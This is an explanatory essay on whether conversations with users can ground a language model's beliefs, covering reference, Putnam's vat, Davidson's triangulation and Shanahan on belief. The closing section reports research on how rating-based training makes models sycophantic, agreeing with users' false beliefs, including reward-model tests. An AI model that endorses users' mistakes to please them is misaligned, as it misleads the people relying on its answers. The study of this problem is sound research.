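# Can exchanges with people keep a language model's beliefs in contact with reality?

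## What a language model learns from, and what the question is

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large collection of writing to predict which piece of text comes next. ChatGPT and Claude are language models with some further training and a chat window. Nearly all the information such a model has about rivers, prices or elections comes from what people wrote about them, though it may also learn from pictures, often with captions.

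The question is whether a language model's beliefs are in touch with the world or only with the writing it learned from. One reply is that conversation partly ties those beliefs to the facts, because people answer the model's questions, correct it, and return to complain that a recipe failed. The objection is that a developer can store any such exchange and train on it later, so a model cannot use the exchange in front of it to determine whether it is in touch with anything outside its data. Training and conversation change different things in a model, and judging either claim takes some knowledge of both.

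### Training

The program contains a neural network, a mesh of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. These strengths are numbers called *weights*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes learning as adjusting the weights when the network makes mistakes.

A language model first learns by predicting text, a stage called *pretraining*. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes a single step. Software splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words (GPT-4 splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics"). The model then receives the start of a passage, such as "The cat is on the", and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that came next in the document and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce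 the error. The weights start out random, so the early predictions are no better than chance, but after billions of such steps they are very good.

Training scores a model's predictions against the document, and nobody checks whether the document is true. When a document contains a falsehood, the model scores better by predicting it. The model still learns facts secondhand, because much of what people write is based on something they saw or measured.

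Developers publish rough descriptions of the documents. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI lists text from Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), reference works, scientific material, source code and sets of images with text. In a similar summary for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic (2026) reports that its crawlers collected material from March 2024 to July 2026. Collection for any model stops at some point, and the documents do not cover what happens afterward.

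*Post-training* follows and uses other signals. Developers may train the model further on example answers. They may also ask people to rank several of its replies to the same prompt, train a second model to predict those rankings, and then adjust the first model's weights so that its replies score higher. For mathematics and programming, they can often reward answers that pass an automatic check, without human judges. These signals differ a good deal in how closely they depend on the facts. A program that crashes has failed whatever anyone thinks of it, whereas a rater who has never been to a town can only rank an answer about its roads by how plausible it looks, unless she checks.

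Conversations with users can also become training data and so affect a later model's weights, though not every conversation is used. Anthropic (2026) says on its Transparency Hub that the training mix for Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include user data from feedback and bug reports, along with data that users have explicitly permitted for training.

### One turn of a chat

A language model reads a chat as one long text, called the *context*, although the user sees two parties taking turns. Software assembles the context from the developer's standing instructions, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies, marks whose turn is whose, and adds any images or search results. The model reads the context and produces probabilities for the next token. A small separate program picks one token, the software adds it to the end, and the cycle repeats until the model produces the marker that ends its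 turn. When the user writes back, the software adds the new message and the model continues from there.

According to Anthropic's developer documentation, its service keeps nothing between requests by default, so a developer's program sends the entire conversation each time. Developers can also write Claude's earlier replies themselves and have the model continue as if it had given them. A newer option, still in beta, stores the conversation on the service for a few minutes so that each request need only contain the new messages, but this doesn't change the model's weights.

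The weights stay fixed while the model is in use, as Millière and Buckner point out, but the model still adapts to what it reads. If a user gives it a few English sentences with their French translations, then one more English sentence, it will supply the French. Researchers call this in-context learning. A user's correction can therefore enter the model's context, its weights, or both. In the context, it takes effect immediately but is lost when the conversation ends, unless a memory feature saves a note and adds it to a later context. Later training can slowly bring the correction into the weights, mixed in with everything else the model learns, and it may then last for the life of the new model.

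The model computes its probabilities from the tokens it is given. The same weights and the same tokens give the same probabilities, apart from small variations in the hardware, whether a person typed the last message ten seconds ago or an engineer copied it from a file. The origin of a message can therefore affect the reply only if it leaves some trace in the tokens.

### The bridge

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether the bridge on the road out of town is open, and the model answers that it is. Nothing in the context indicates this, so the answer comes from the model's weights, which were trained on text written before the developer stopped collecting it. The user drives to the bridge, finds a barrier across the road, and types that the bridge is closed. The model replies that its earlier answer was wrong, that the bridge is closed, and that there is another way round. The developer stores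 the *transcript*, the record of the exchange. Some months later, if the user has agreed, the developer may include that transcript among the many documents it uses to train its next model.

The model's weights have not changed by the end of the day, so if a second user opens a new chat and asks about the same bridge, the model will probably answer "open" again.

People disagree about whether models believe anything, and there is reason to doubt that they do. Millière and Buckner observe that a model prompted to answer as a bird scientist will tend to be right about birds, while the same model prompted to answer as a conspiracy theorist may claim that birds are robots. For the bridge example, a thin sense of "believe" is enough. The model believes that the bridge is closed if it has that information and uses it when answering as an assistant, including for questions that don't mention the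 bridge, such as how long the drive to the next town will take.

The question of whether the model is in touch with reality here could be about its words, its beliefs, or its understanding of its own situation.

**Do the model's words refer to the bridge?** *Reference* is the relation between a word and the thing it is about. Calling the model's first answer a mistake seems to assume that its words have some reference, since "the bridge is open" is false only if "the bridge" picks out that bridge. But perhaps the reader, not the model, supplies the reference. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that a model's words may inherit reference from the history of the text it learned from, while *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) defends the view that reference also requires a speaker's intentions.

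**Do the facts about the bridge help determine what the model believes?** A belief is in *epistemic contact* with the facts when they help to shape it and can expose errors in it. A rough test is whether the belief would change if the fact were different. If there had been no barrier that morning, the model's first answer would have been the same, so it was in contact only with the state of the bridge some time before, not on that day. The model would not have revised its answer, though, because the user would have driven across and had nothing to complain about. This second link depends on the user. If she is lying, or has stopped at the wrong bridge, the model may still answer "closed" when the bridge is open.

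**Can the model tell that the exchange is live?** A *live exchange* is a conversation in which the model's replies reach a person or tool whose next message can depend on them. The belief that one is in a live exchange is a *self-locating belief*, which is a belief about one's own position, such as that today is Tuesday. A model could have a complete description of the bridge and still not know whether it is in a live exchange.

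A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. A philosopher who thinks that reference requires intentions, and that models have none, can deny that the model's words are about the bridge and still grant that its revised answer depends on the barrier, as a fuel gauge's needle depends on the fuel. The model's first answer may well be the opposite case, in which the words refer to the right bridge but the day's facts did nothing to shape the belief.

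Being in contact with reality is also different from knowing that a conversation is live. The user's message carries information about the barrier into the model's reply, even if the model can't tell the live conversation from a copy of it. And a model might correctly work out, from a date and some fresh search results in its context, that a person is waiting for its reply, but then believe her when she is joking about the barrier.

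The stored transcript gives yet another mixture. When a later model trains on it, the barrier still affects what that model comes to believe, because the user would not have complained without it. But nothing the later model outputs can make the user check the bridge again. She went home months ago, and the county may have reopened the bridge since then.

### The brain in a vat

Philosophers had a version of this worry long before language models existed. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), the philosopher Hilary Putnam discussed a brain kept alive in nutrients outside any body, with a powerful computer feeding its nerves the signals that a normal life would produce. It seems to the brain that it is eating, working and talking to friends. A sceptic asks how anyone can know that they are not such a brain.

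Putnam's reply depends on how words get their meaning. It assumes what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* calls a causal constraint: a term refers to an object only if there is an appropriate causal connection between the two. To motivate this, Putnam imagined a Martian, on a planet without trees, who sees a blob of paint that happens to look like a tree and forms a mental image exactly like a human's image of one. Intuitively, the Martian's image is not an image *of* a tree, because no tree helped cause it. Similarly, if a brain has always been in a vat, its words "tree" and "vat" have no connection with trees or vats. At most they refer to whatever in the computer produces its tree-like and vat-like experiences. So when the brain thinks "I am a brain in a vat", its thought is false, and it isn't about the situation that worries the sceptic. The sentence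 is also false for anybody outside a vat, so Putnam concluded that nobody can think it and be right.

In *Brain in a Vat*, Ma, Zhang and Zhu (2023) argue that current language models are no more than brains in vats, because they learn statistical patterns in text and cannot connect the symbols with real things. To make that connection, they argue, models need to act in the world through repeated trial and error. As a preliminary illustration, they let two sessions of GPT-4 talk to each other, starting from the remark that it is hot today. After a round or so of advice about sunscreen, the sessions were mostly thanking each other, and they went on doing so. The example illustrates the argument well but is weak evidence for it. Post-training had made both sessions polite and helpful, and neither had anything it needed to find out, so two polite people with nothing to discuss might not have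 done much better.

The comparison is also imperfect, because Putnam's brain is completely cut off from the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism and Content Externalism* points out that in his version no scientist or machine created the vat. Presumably that matters because a scientist who had seen trees could pass on something of them through the simulation. Much of a language model's training text was written by people who have seen trees, so the model has what Millière and Buckner call an indirect causal link to the world, which Putnam's brain lacks. They add that this link may not be enough, because some theories of representation require more, such as a standard by which the system's states count as correct or incorrect about the world. The dispute is then over what "appropriate" means in the causal constraint, and the vat example alone does not settle it.

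Suppose the optimists are right that a model's words refer. *Brains in a Vat*, a reply to Putnam, claims that his argument may rule out a comprehensive illusion but does little to rule out partial ones. A woman who lived an ordinary life until last night and woke this morning in the vat still means bridges when she says "bridge", but her belief that she is looking at one is false, and she cannot tell. A deployed model is closer to her than to Putnam's brain, because it learned its words from text with a real history but the source of its current input remains an open question.

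Having reference would also not be the same as knowing that one has it. *Brains in a Vat, Subjectivity, and the Causal Theory of Reference* (1992) examines a widespread response to Putnam, that if causes outside our view fix what our words mean, then we do not know what we mean. The article denies that this follows from causal theories in general, but finds that Putnam's particular argument for his theory does commit him to it.

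### Partly grounding and settling

*Grounding* is whatever connects a system's words or internal states to things outside language. People use the term for both reference and epistemic contact, which is one reason they talk past each other. The claim that conversation *partly grounds* a model's beliefs is mainly about epistemic contact. It means that exchanges with people make the beliefs depend on the facts more than they otherwise would, and give errors some chance of being discovered. This can be true even if some users lie and some models ignore what users tell them.

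A much stronger claim would be that such an exchange *proves* the model is in touch with something outside its data. In the bridge case, the user's message is good evidence that the bridge is closed, but it isn't proof, since anyone can type the same words without having been near the bridge, and the same words can appear in a training file. This point refutes the stronger claim but not the weaker one. Similarly, an experiment in which corrections from users made a model more accurate would support partial grounding, but would not show that the model can rule out being in a replay.

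It also matters who is trying to settle the question. An engineer with access to the server logs can usually find out whether a conversation involved a person. The model has only its weights and its context, so unless someone puts the logs in the context, it has to judge from the text.

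## Arguments that conversation connects a model's words to things

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), a paper on what a system can learn from text alone. They imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands who message each other over an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen either island, but it listens for so long that it becomes good at predicting how each islander will reply. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering one of them itself.

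Bender and Koller predicted that the octopus would manage small talk but fail when the islander wanted help with something new, such as building a coconut catapult. But Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that current language models often give plausible answers to such questions, so in their version of the story the islanders may never notice that the octopus is answering. The original worry still applies, because even if every reply makes sense to the islander, the octopus has only ever handled signals, and she seems to supply the meaning herself.

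The story illustrates Bender and Koller's argument that a model trained only on form does not learn meaning. They define form as anything observable in language, such as marks, bytes or sounds, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, above all what a speaker intends to communicate. They argue that nobody can learn a relation from only one side of it, and such a model receives only form.

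This conclusion is about learning, which differs slightly from reference. A courier who recites a Finnish message without knowing the language still delivers words that refer to things. Mandelkern and Linzen note that Bender and Koller did not directly consider whether a system like the octopus could produce meaningful language, as opposed to learning what language means.

The octopus is also an odd argument against conversation, because it ends up in one. While it eavesdrops, it resembles a model in pretraining. Once it cuts the cable, it can send a message and see what comes back. Bender and Koller objected that a system with only form cannot form and test guesses about what speakers intend. The octopus can now do this, because if it uses "coconut" strangely, the islander will be puzzled and will probably tell it so. But it receives her reply only as more signals. The case for conversation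 therefore depends on whether replies from someone who handles coconuts can help connect the octopus's words to things in a way that old messages could not.

### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen reject the premise that a model receives only form. In their example, a logic student named Luke first learns of the mathematician Peano from a one-sentence article. It says that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, but Gödel did. If Luke texts the claim to a friend, he makes a false statement about Peano, not a true one about Gödel, even though Gödel is the man who fits what Luke believes. Ants whose trail happens to spell out the same sentence make no statement about anyone.

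Unlike the ants, Luke got the name from a writer, who got it from other people, and so on back to Peano. Accounts that explain reference through this kind of history are *externalist*, meaning that what a word refers to depends at least partly on things outside the head of the person using it. Saul Kripke described a long chain of people who pass a name on after someone first gives it. Hilary Putnam added that people defer to experts, so someone who cannot tell a beech from an elm still means beeches by "beech", and is wrong if he calls an elm a beech.

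A model trained on Luke's article would be in much the same position as Luke. The text it learned from has a history of people referring to things, even though the model has no access to that history. Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether a model's word "Peano" refers depends on whether the model's use of it continues the chain in the right way, and that belonging to a community of speakers would be enough. They don't claim that models' words do refer. A sceptic may reply that a speaker must at least intend to use a word as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that something like this may be true, but warn against asking more of a model than of a small child, who refers to things without any clear idea of what a speech community is.

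Other philosophers disagree about what can be a link in the chain. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, uses Kripke's theory to argue that models' words inherit reference from the training text. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, replies that this strategy is needlessly controversial. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that a model's uses of names are not connected to human chains of communication, though its outputs may still have meaning that derives from the intentions behind its design. The disagreement is hard to resolve by looking at models, because everybody accepts the same facts about training. They disagree about whether adjusting weights to predict a name is a way of picking it up from other speakers.

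Mandelkern and Linzen end with a thought experiment about Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only link to the outside is a screen that displays text and lets him send messages with his brainwaves. He gradually learns to use it competently, and his messages range from remarks about Peano to demands to be let out. Mandelkern and Linzen expect most people to accept that Izzy has joined the speech community and that his "Peano" refers to Peano.

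If that is right, a speaker can refer to things without perceiving them. It doesn't follow that a speaker can do so without interaction, because Izzy has no contact with objects but plenty of interaction with his correspondents. Luke comes closer to a case without interaction, since he could not ask the article questions, but he learned the rest of his English by talking to people.

In a better test, Izzy's send function is broken from the day he is born, so he reads for thirty years and composes sentences that nobody receives. When one of them contains "Peano", the name has the same history as before, and it is hard to see why it should now fail to refer. But it becomes less clear whether he has learned a language or only a very long pattern, since nobody has ever treated him as a speaker. Intuitions will probably differ, and the appeal to history doesn't decide the case without an account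 of what it takes to join a speech community. Patrick Butlin, a philosopher mentioned by Mandelkern and Linzen, draws the line here. He argues that externalism secures reference for chatbots but not for language models as such.

Conversation is probably not needed to connect a famous name to its bearer, though it may help make a model a member of the community that uses the name. Its role is clearer for things the training text never mentioned. Suppose a user writes that she has adopted a cat and named it Biscuit, and the model replies that Biscuit may hide for the first few days. The training text contains the word "biscuit" many thousands of times, but never as the name of this cat. If the reply is about her cat, her message makes the connection. Similarly, "the bridge on the road out of town" fits many bridges until somebody indicates which town.

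Conversation must constantly connect a model's words to particular things, and for most of the things people ask about, such as someone's cat, there is no other way to make the connection. Still, this requires very little that is special to conversation. A written note giving the cat's name would work as well, without anyone having to reply.

### Contact through the user

Jessica Pepp, a philosopher at Uppsala University, suggests in *Reference without intentions in large language models* (2025) that a model may come into contact with objects through its exchanges with users, because it comes into contact with whatever shaped a user's input. Reynolds (2026) reports and answers this suggestion in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*. Pepp also distinguishes the meaning that words get from a speaker's beliefs and intentions from the meaning they get from the language, two sources that usually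 occur together in human speech. *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?* argues that a model's words have meaning only from the language, which makes them different from ours but doesn't make their meaning an illusion.

In the bridge case, a chain of this kind runs from the barrier, through what the driver sees and types, to the model's reply. This chain connects the reply to the particular barrier that was across the road this morning, which the history of the word "barrier" can't do because it leads back only to barriers in general.

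People depend on such chains too. Someone who hears about the barrier over the phone can talk about it, worry about it and ask who put it there without having seen it. Coelho Mollo and Millière make the same point with enriched uranium, which people can talk about even though hardly anyone has been near it. If secondhand contact is enough to connect people's words to things, a critic needs some further reason to say it isn't enough for a model's.

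Reynolds answers that this depends on what the user sends. If she sends a live image of the bridge, the model gets perceptual input of its own. If she only types, the model inherits its contact with the bridge from her, because she did the perceiving, and it can't learn from the exchange when she was wrong.

The objection that someone else did the perceiving only slightly weakens Pepp's suggestion, as long as the suggestion is only about reference. Reynolds doesn't seem to intend a stronger objection. He says he contests none of the recent arguments that models' words or states can be about things. He denies that a system can detect and repair its new errors just because its words refer. He sets separate conditions for that, which belong with the arguments about correction.

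His point about reporting back is correct for a single message but a little too strong for a long exchange. A driver who stopped at the wrong bridge may later find the right one open and write again to say so. But nothing in the exchange makes her do this, and until she does, or another source turns up, the model has only her earlier report to rely on.

Too many things shaped the driver's message, a difficulty Reynolds does not raise. The barrier did, but so did the road crew who put it there, the keyboard on her phone, and the teacher who taught her to spell "closed". Presumably the model's reply is about the bridge and not about her keyboard. The difficulty is greater if she has stopped at the wrong bridge. The barrier that caused her message is then at the old mill, but the words she typed describe the bridge on the road out of town, so the cause of the message and the history of its words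 connect it to different bridges. Contact with whatever shaped the input is not enough to determine which of these things the words are about. Something else has to single out one cause, and philosophers have at least two proposals for what that is.

### States with a job

One proposal is that a state represents a thing when its function is to carry information about that thing. Coelho Mollo and Millière develop this idea for language models. They distinguish five things that people call grounding, and think the one that matters is *referential* grounding, the connection between a representation and something in the world. Other kinds connect words with sensory images, other words, or a store of facts.

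The remaining kind, *communicative* grounding, is the one conversation most obviously provides. Two speakers do it when they make sure they mean the same thing, as when one asks "the old bridge or the new one?" This is useful, but it coordinates speakers whose words already have some connection to the world. Two systems could match their vocabularies perfectly without either vocabulary being about anything. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that only the referential kind is relevant, though he thinks the problem of how models could have it remains unsolved.

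Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that an internal state must meet two conditions to represent something. It must carry information about the thing through some chain of causes, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. They use the heart to explain what a function is. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only pumping is their function, because that is how past hearts helped animals survive. Similarly, some cells in the visual part of the brain have the function of detecting edges, because natural selection favoured them for it. If such a cell fires when there is no edge, it misrepresents the scene.

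Functions help with the problem of too many causes. A state may depend on edges, lighting and the health of the retina, but its function concerns only one of these. Functions also allow for error, because a state can perform its function badly. Causal contact alone does not, since there is no incorrect way for a barrier to cause a message.

Language models meet the information condition fairly easily, since people who deal with the world wrote the text. The function condition is harder to meet because a model succeeds in pretraining by predicting words, whether or not they are true. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore look to post-training. In their simplified example, judges rank answers only by how much truth and how little falsehood they contain. Internal states that track the facts help to produce the preferred answers, so training strengthens them. These states are then in the model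 *because* they track the facts, which gives them a function whose success depends on something outside language.

On the selection account, human feedback lets people who know something about the world affect which internal states survive. This is only a limited form of exchange, because the judge picks one of two answers and the model gets no explanation. A user's correction during a chat doesn't select any states, because it leaves the weights unchanged. If the selection account is right, a chat uses states that already have functions. It can give states new functions only if a developer later trains on the chat or on the user's rating of it.

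Much also depends on what the judges respond to. In the simplified example they care only about truth, but real raters like answers for many reasons. Reynolds observes that ratings do track a fact about the world, what raters approve of, and that a model can become very accurate about this while its claims are wrong about their subject. This is particularly awkward for the selection account, which holds that the history of selection helps to determine what a state is about. If a state survived because it helped the model please people who had never seen the bridge, its function may be to represent what people find believable about bridges. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore limit their claim to domains where the judges emphasised factual accuracy.

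The selection need not involve people. Automatic tests of a computer program also favour some states over others, and Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that even pretraining can sometimes provide this selection. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on written records of moves in the board game Othello. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board, yet it developed an internal record of which player held each square. When researchers altered this record so that one of the opponent's discs counted as the model's own, its predictions changed to fit the altered board. Othello is an unusually favourable case, because the list of moves completely determines the position, whereas text about bridges does not completely determine the facts about them. The example still shows how a state could acquire a function concerning something other than words without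 anyone conversing with the model or rating its answers.

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, also doubts that post-training is decisive. As Reynolds summarises his view, models produce apparently meaningful text without post-training, so it can't be what makes the text meaningful. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that pretraining contributes some meaning and still hold that judges who care about truth contribute more. In either case, the user chatting with the model plays a small part.

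### Two speakers and a table

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that interaction is essential to connecting words to things. In "The Second Person" (1992), he considers a child who is learning to say "table" when one is nearby. She could be responding to the table, the light that reaches her eyes, or the activity in her nerves, since all of these belong to the same chain of causes and are present each time she says the word. We say she is responding to the table because we respond to tables too, and we notice that she makes the same sound whenever we see one. A line from the child to the cause of her response and a line from us to the cause of ours meet at the table. A third line joins the child and us, because we react to each other.

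Davidson called this *triangulation*, after the surveyor's method of measuring the distance to something by sighting it from two places. In "Rational Animals" (1982) he compares a creature on its own to someone fixed to one spot, who can tell an object's direction but not its distance. He thought the second creature also introduces the idea of a mistake. If the child says "table" and her father shakes his head, there is a gap between how she takes things to be and how they are. Davidson thought a creature that had never communicated with anyone would have no use for the idea of a mistake. He did not think triangulation was sufficient for thought, since animals react to each other and to the same objects without having a language.

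This is the most ambitious case for conversation, because on Davidson's view conversation helps determine what words and thoughts are about. But the argument needs a particular sort of conversation. In the chat about the bridge, the user has her own connection to the bridge because she is standing in front of it. There is also a two-way connection between her and the model, since each one's messages depend on the other's, but it is probably lopsided. Pütz and Esposito (2024), in *Performance without understanding*, argue that ChatGPT relies on its human partner to repair the conversation when something goes wrong.

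The triangle has all three corners, but the side connecting the model to the bridge is missing. The model responds to the bridge only by responding to the user, so its line runs along hers instead of crossing it at the barrier. Davidson's question about the child therefore has no answer when asked about the model. Nothing in the exchange settles whether the model's "closed" is a response to the barrier or to the word "closed" in her message, because the two always occur together.

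Davidson came close to this verdict himself in "Turing's Test" (1990). He discussed a judge who exchanges typed messages with a machine, and concluded that the messages alone can't show whether the machine means anything by its words. To tell, the judge would also have to see how the machine's words are connected with things.

If the user sends a photograph of the barrier, she supplies the missing side, because the model then has its own line to the barrier. She and the model can now disagree about what they see. She may write that the closing date on the sign is Monday, and the model may reply that it looks like Tuesday in the picture. A camera feed or a traffic sensor would also work, and would not depend on her choosing what to photograph.

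A text chat can have the whole triangle when it is about a poem or a piece of code, but not when it is about a bridge or a cat. When a user pastes in a sonnet and asks where the argument turns, the user and the model both respond to the sonnet and to each other, and either can point to a line the other has misread. The same is true of a computer program that both can run.

It is unclear how many of a model's words could get their content this way. Davidson did not require a separate triangle for every word, a requirement that would have prevented people from talking about Napoleon. He thought that some words must get their content from triangles and that others can depend on those words. Perhaps a model could start with words for sonnets and programs, but these are far removed from words for bridges, and the model would have to connect the two mostly through more text.

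Izzy's case shows how the two pictures differ, because he has never shared any object with anyone except the words on his screen. If Davidson is right, it is at least doubtful that Izzy means bridges by "bridge". Readers who feel sure that he does have a reason to think Davidson asked for too much. Davidson's supporters might answer that the story is persuasive because Izzy is human, so we assume he has a mind like ours and lacks only information. A language model also shares only words with people, but it has no human brain, so the case that its words refer to things depends on which of these reactions one trusts.

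*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) suggests a role for conversation that doesn't require taking sides. No one can inspect the link between another person's word and its object. We decide that someone is referring to Paris because she can tell it from other places, answer questions about it, accept corrections and return to the topic later. Models can do a fair amount of this, such as distinguishing Paris in France from Paris in Texas. Rhee concludes that any reference they have derives from human practice, through the text people have produced. On a view like this, conversation can help us find out whether a model's words are about a particular bridge. We can ask which bridge it means, describe another nearby, and see whether it keeps the two apart. If it does, that is evidence that its words refer, though something other than the conversation may have made them refer.

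### Referring and being right

Even if one of these arguments succeeds, and a model's words are about the things they seem to be about, its beliefs may still be false. Luke's one substantial belief about Peano is false, and it is a false belief *about Peano* only because the name refers to him. Coelho Mollo and Millière make a similar point about a model that sometimes makes things up. Its states can still represent the world, because that depends on the function training gave them, not on how well they perform it.

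Davidson would object to taking this argument too far. In "A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge" (1983), he argued that most of anyone's beliefs must be true, because what the simplest ones are about depends on what normally causes them. That conclusion holds only for a creature whose beliefs got their content in the way he describes, and it doesn't guarantee that any particular belief is true, such as a driver's belief about the state of a bridge this morning.

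The history-of-use account offers no such protection. If a model learned about the planets entirely from horoscope columns, its word "Saturn" would have as good a history as anyone's, going back through the columnists and astronomers to people who pointed at a light in the sky. But most of the beliefs it expressed about Saturn would be false. Talking to its readers might not help. They might well correct it when it put Saturn in the wrong sign, since anyone can look that up, but still welcome its false claims about how Saturn was affecting their marriages.

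## Arguments that conversation can correct a model's beliefs

A reader can correct a model that learned about Saturn from horoscopes only if the reader knows the facts, notices the error and points it out, and the model then changes what it says. Some philosophers think that being open to this kind of correction is part of having beliefs, while others think a model could have beliefs without it.

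### Belief and the ability to check

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) compares Bob, a person, with BOT, a simple chatbot built on a language model. Both correctly say that Burundi is the country south of Rwanda. But Bob could check his answer by looking at a map, asking someone who knows the region, or arguing the point with a friend. Shanahan holds that a person or system can have beliefs about the world we share only if it can update them appropriately on evidence from that world. BOT can't, so in his view it does not, properly speaking, believe anything about Burundi.

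This condition applies to the believer as a whole, rather than to each belief. Bob may never open an atlas, and he may be wrong about half of Africa, but he still has beliefs because he could find out. Getting more countries right would not make BOT a believer.

Shanahan applies the condition to whole systems. He thinks the network alone has no more beliefs than an encyclopedia, which contains the fact about Burundi without believing it. A chatbot adds software that manages the turns of a conversation, and in 2022 he thought nothing in this could amount to forming beliefs. He found it more tempting to speak of belief if a system regularly consulted a reliable website and edited its own network to stay accurate, though he stressed how different such a system would still be from a person. He also imagined a system that makes guesses about a picture, checks them, perhaps by asking a person,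 and trains itself to stop making false ones. He thought talk of belief might be less of a problem there.

Most systems that handled pictures did not work like this. Their networks were fixed, and one of them might answer "dog" because the picture showed a kennel. Shanahan was equally cautious about robots. The SayCan robot combined a language model's suggestions for the next action with a separate estimate, based on its sensors, of which actions were possible. It could fetch a sponge, but he thought its use of language was far too limited to compare with a person's.

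Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, explains that his earlier writing was about when the word "belief" is appropriate, and that he had not meant that chatbots are *just* text predictors. He describes a series of systems that runs from the bare network to a chatbot, then to systems that take in images, retrieve web pages or run code, and finally to robots and characters in virtual worlds. Caution about using the word becomes less necessary at each step. Even a chatbot that talks as well as any person is low in the series, because it cannot go and look. If someone asks whether the pot over there is full of water, a person can walk across, look in and report back. Shanahan thinks the word "belief" belongs originally to situations like this, where somebody finds something out and then speaks and acts differently.

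A chatbot cannot look into the pot, but it can ask the user to. She reports that the pot is empty, and the model tells her to fill it before she lights the stove. Together they have done everything in Shanahan's scene. A man who is ill in bed and sends his daughter to look surely comes to believe that the pot is empty when she tells him so. Shanahan could answer that the man has looked into hundreds of pots himself, so he has some idea of when to doubt his daughter. That seems right, but it makes the difference one of degree, which fits the 2024 account better than the unqualified verdict on BOT. By that measure, current assistants that can search the web, read photographs and run code also rank well above BOT.

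Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, test more directly whether the word "believe" is useful. They infer a single degree of belief from a model's outputs and ask whether it helps an observer predict the model's responses to new prompts. They find that it is useful to describe highly capable models as holding beliefs. This supports the thin sense of "believe" that the bridge example relies on, but it doesn't satisfy Shanahan's condition, because someone who ignores evidence can also be very predictable.

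### Can ratings give a model beliefs?

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, start from the idea that truth is the standard of correctness for beliefs, so a false belief is defective. A woman who works in a bank makes no mistake if she imagines that she is head chef at a French restaurant, but she does if she believes it.

The standard for the internal states of a model that has only had pretraining is how well they help predict text, rather than whether they are true. Such a model may well contain a picture of the world, and it may be accurate. But a simpler, false picture that predicted the text better would meet this standard better. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that these states are not generally beliefs, even if they represent things.

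Hofweber and colleagues think post-training can give a language model beliefs. People who rate a model's replies can reward it for being truthful, as well as for being brief or helpful. As on Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, this training gives some of the model's internal states the further function of being true, so those states can be beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues think a camera could have the same effect, and so could pretraining on text that developers had chosen because it was true. Text that merely happened to be true would not be enough, because their argument is about what the states are supposed to do.

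Pretraining probably doesn't fall this far short. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, agree that training puts no direct pressure on a model to represent the truth, since it teaches the model to predict text and then to tell people what they want to hear. But they think representing the world may be a good *means* of predicting text, because some grasp of physics would help a model predict a physics textbook. Training could then select for states that track the world. Hofweber and colleagues would reply that training selects such states only for how well they predict, as the example of the simpler false picture shows. But natural selection would presumably also preserve a false belief that kept an animal alive, such as that every long thin thing in the grass is a snake, and few people conclude that animals have no beliefs.

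The case for post-training depends on whether raters reward truth. Hofweber and colleagues themselves raise the worry that a rater can reward only what she believes to be true. This may not be serious if she is usually right, just as a teacher who sometimes marks a correct sum wrong is still teaching arithmetic. It would be more damaging if raters rewarded replies for agreeing with people.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to endorse a user's false belief. RLHF is the kind of post-training that uses ratings. Developers usually fit a reward score to the raters' choices, so that the difference between two replies' scores matches the log-odds that raters prefer one to the other. If raters prefer a reply with probability P, the log-odds are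 log(P/(1 − P)), which is zero for an even split and rises with P.

When a user says something false, a model can agree with her or correct her. For every pair of one agreeing reply and one correcting reply, Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing one. They then average these log-odds, giving more weight to replies the model is more likely to produce. They prove that if the raters' choices fit the scoring model, agreeing replies get a higher average score than correcting ones exactly when this average is positive. Light training on the scores then makes the model more likely to agree with the user's mistake, though the increase is small if the model almost never agreed with such mistakes before training.

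Because the average uses log-odds, a few excellent corrections can make the scores favour correction even when raters usually prefer agreement. Suppose there are ten equally likely corrections, and an agreeing reply beats nine of them by 60 to 40 but loses to the tenth, a very clear one, by 99 to 1. The log-odds are about 0.41 for each of the nine and −4.6 for the tenth. They average about −0.09, which slightly favours correction, although raters preferred agreement in nine of the ten comparisons.

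Shapira and colleagues also tested some publicly available reward models, the programs that produce these scores, on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the language model's answer. Each reward model scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each prompt. Agreeing replies got the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. Correcting replies did better on most prompts, but a reward that favours the user's mistake about a third of the time is a poor guide to truth.

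*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three collections of human choices between replies and finds the preferred replies only modestly more agreeable. Raters in two of the collections, Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, often favour replies that validate the user, while raters in the third, Community Alignment, often penalise them. These findings weaken the simple explanation that models flatter people because raters like flattery. They do not show that raters like truth, though, since a reply can disagree with the user and still be wrong. Users are also often right, so raters may reward agreement for a good reason and still teach the model to agree even when the user is wrong.

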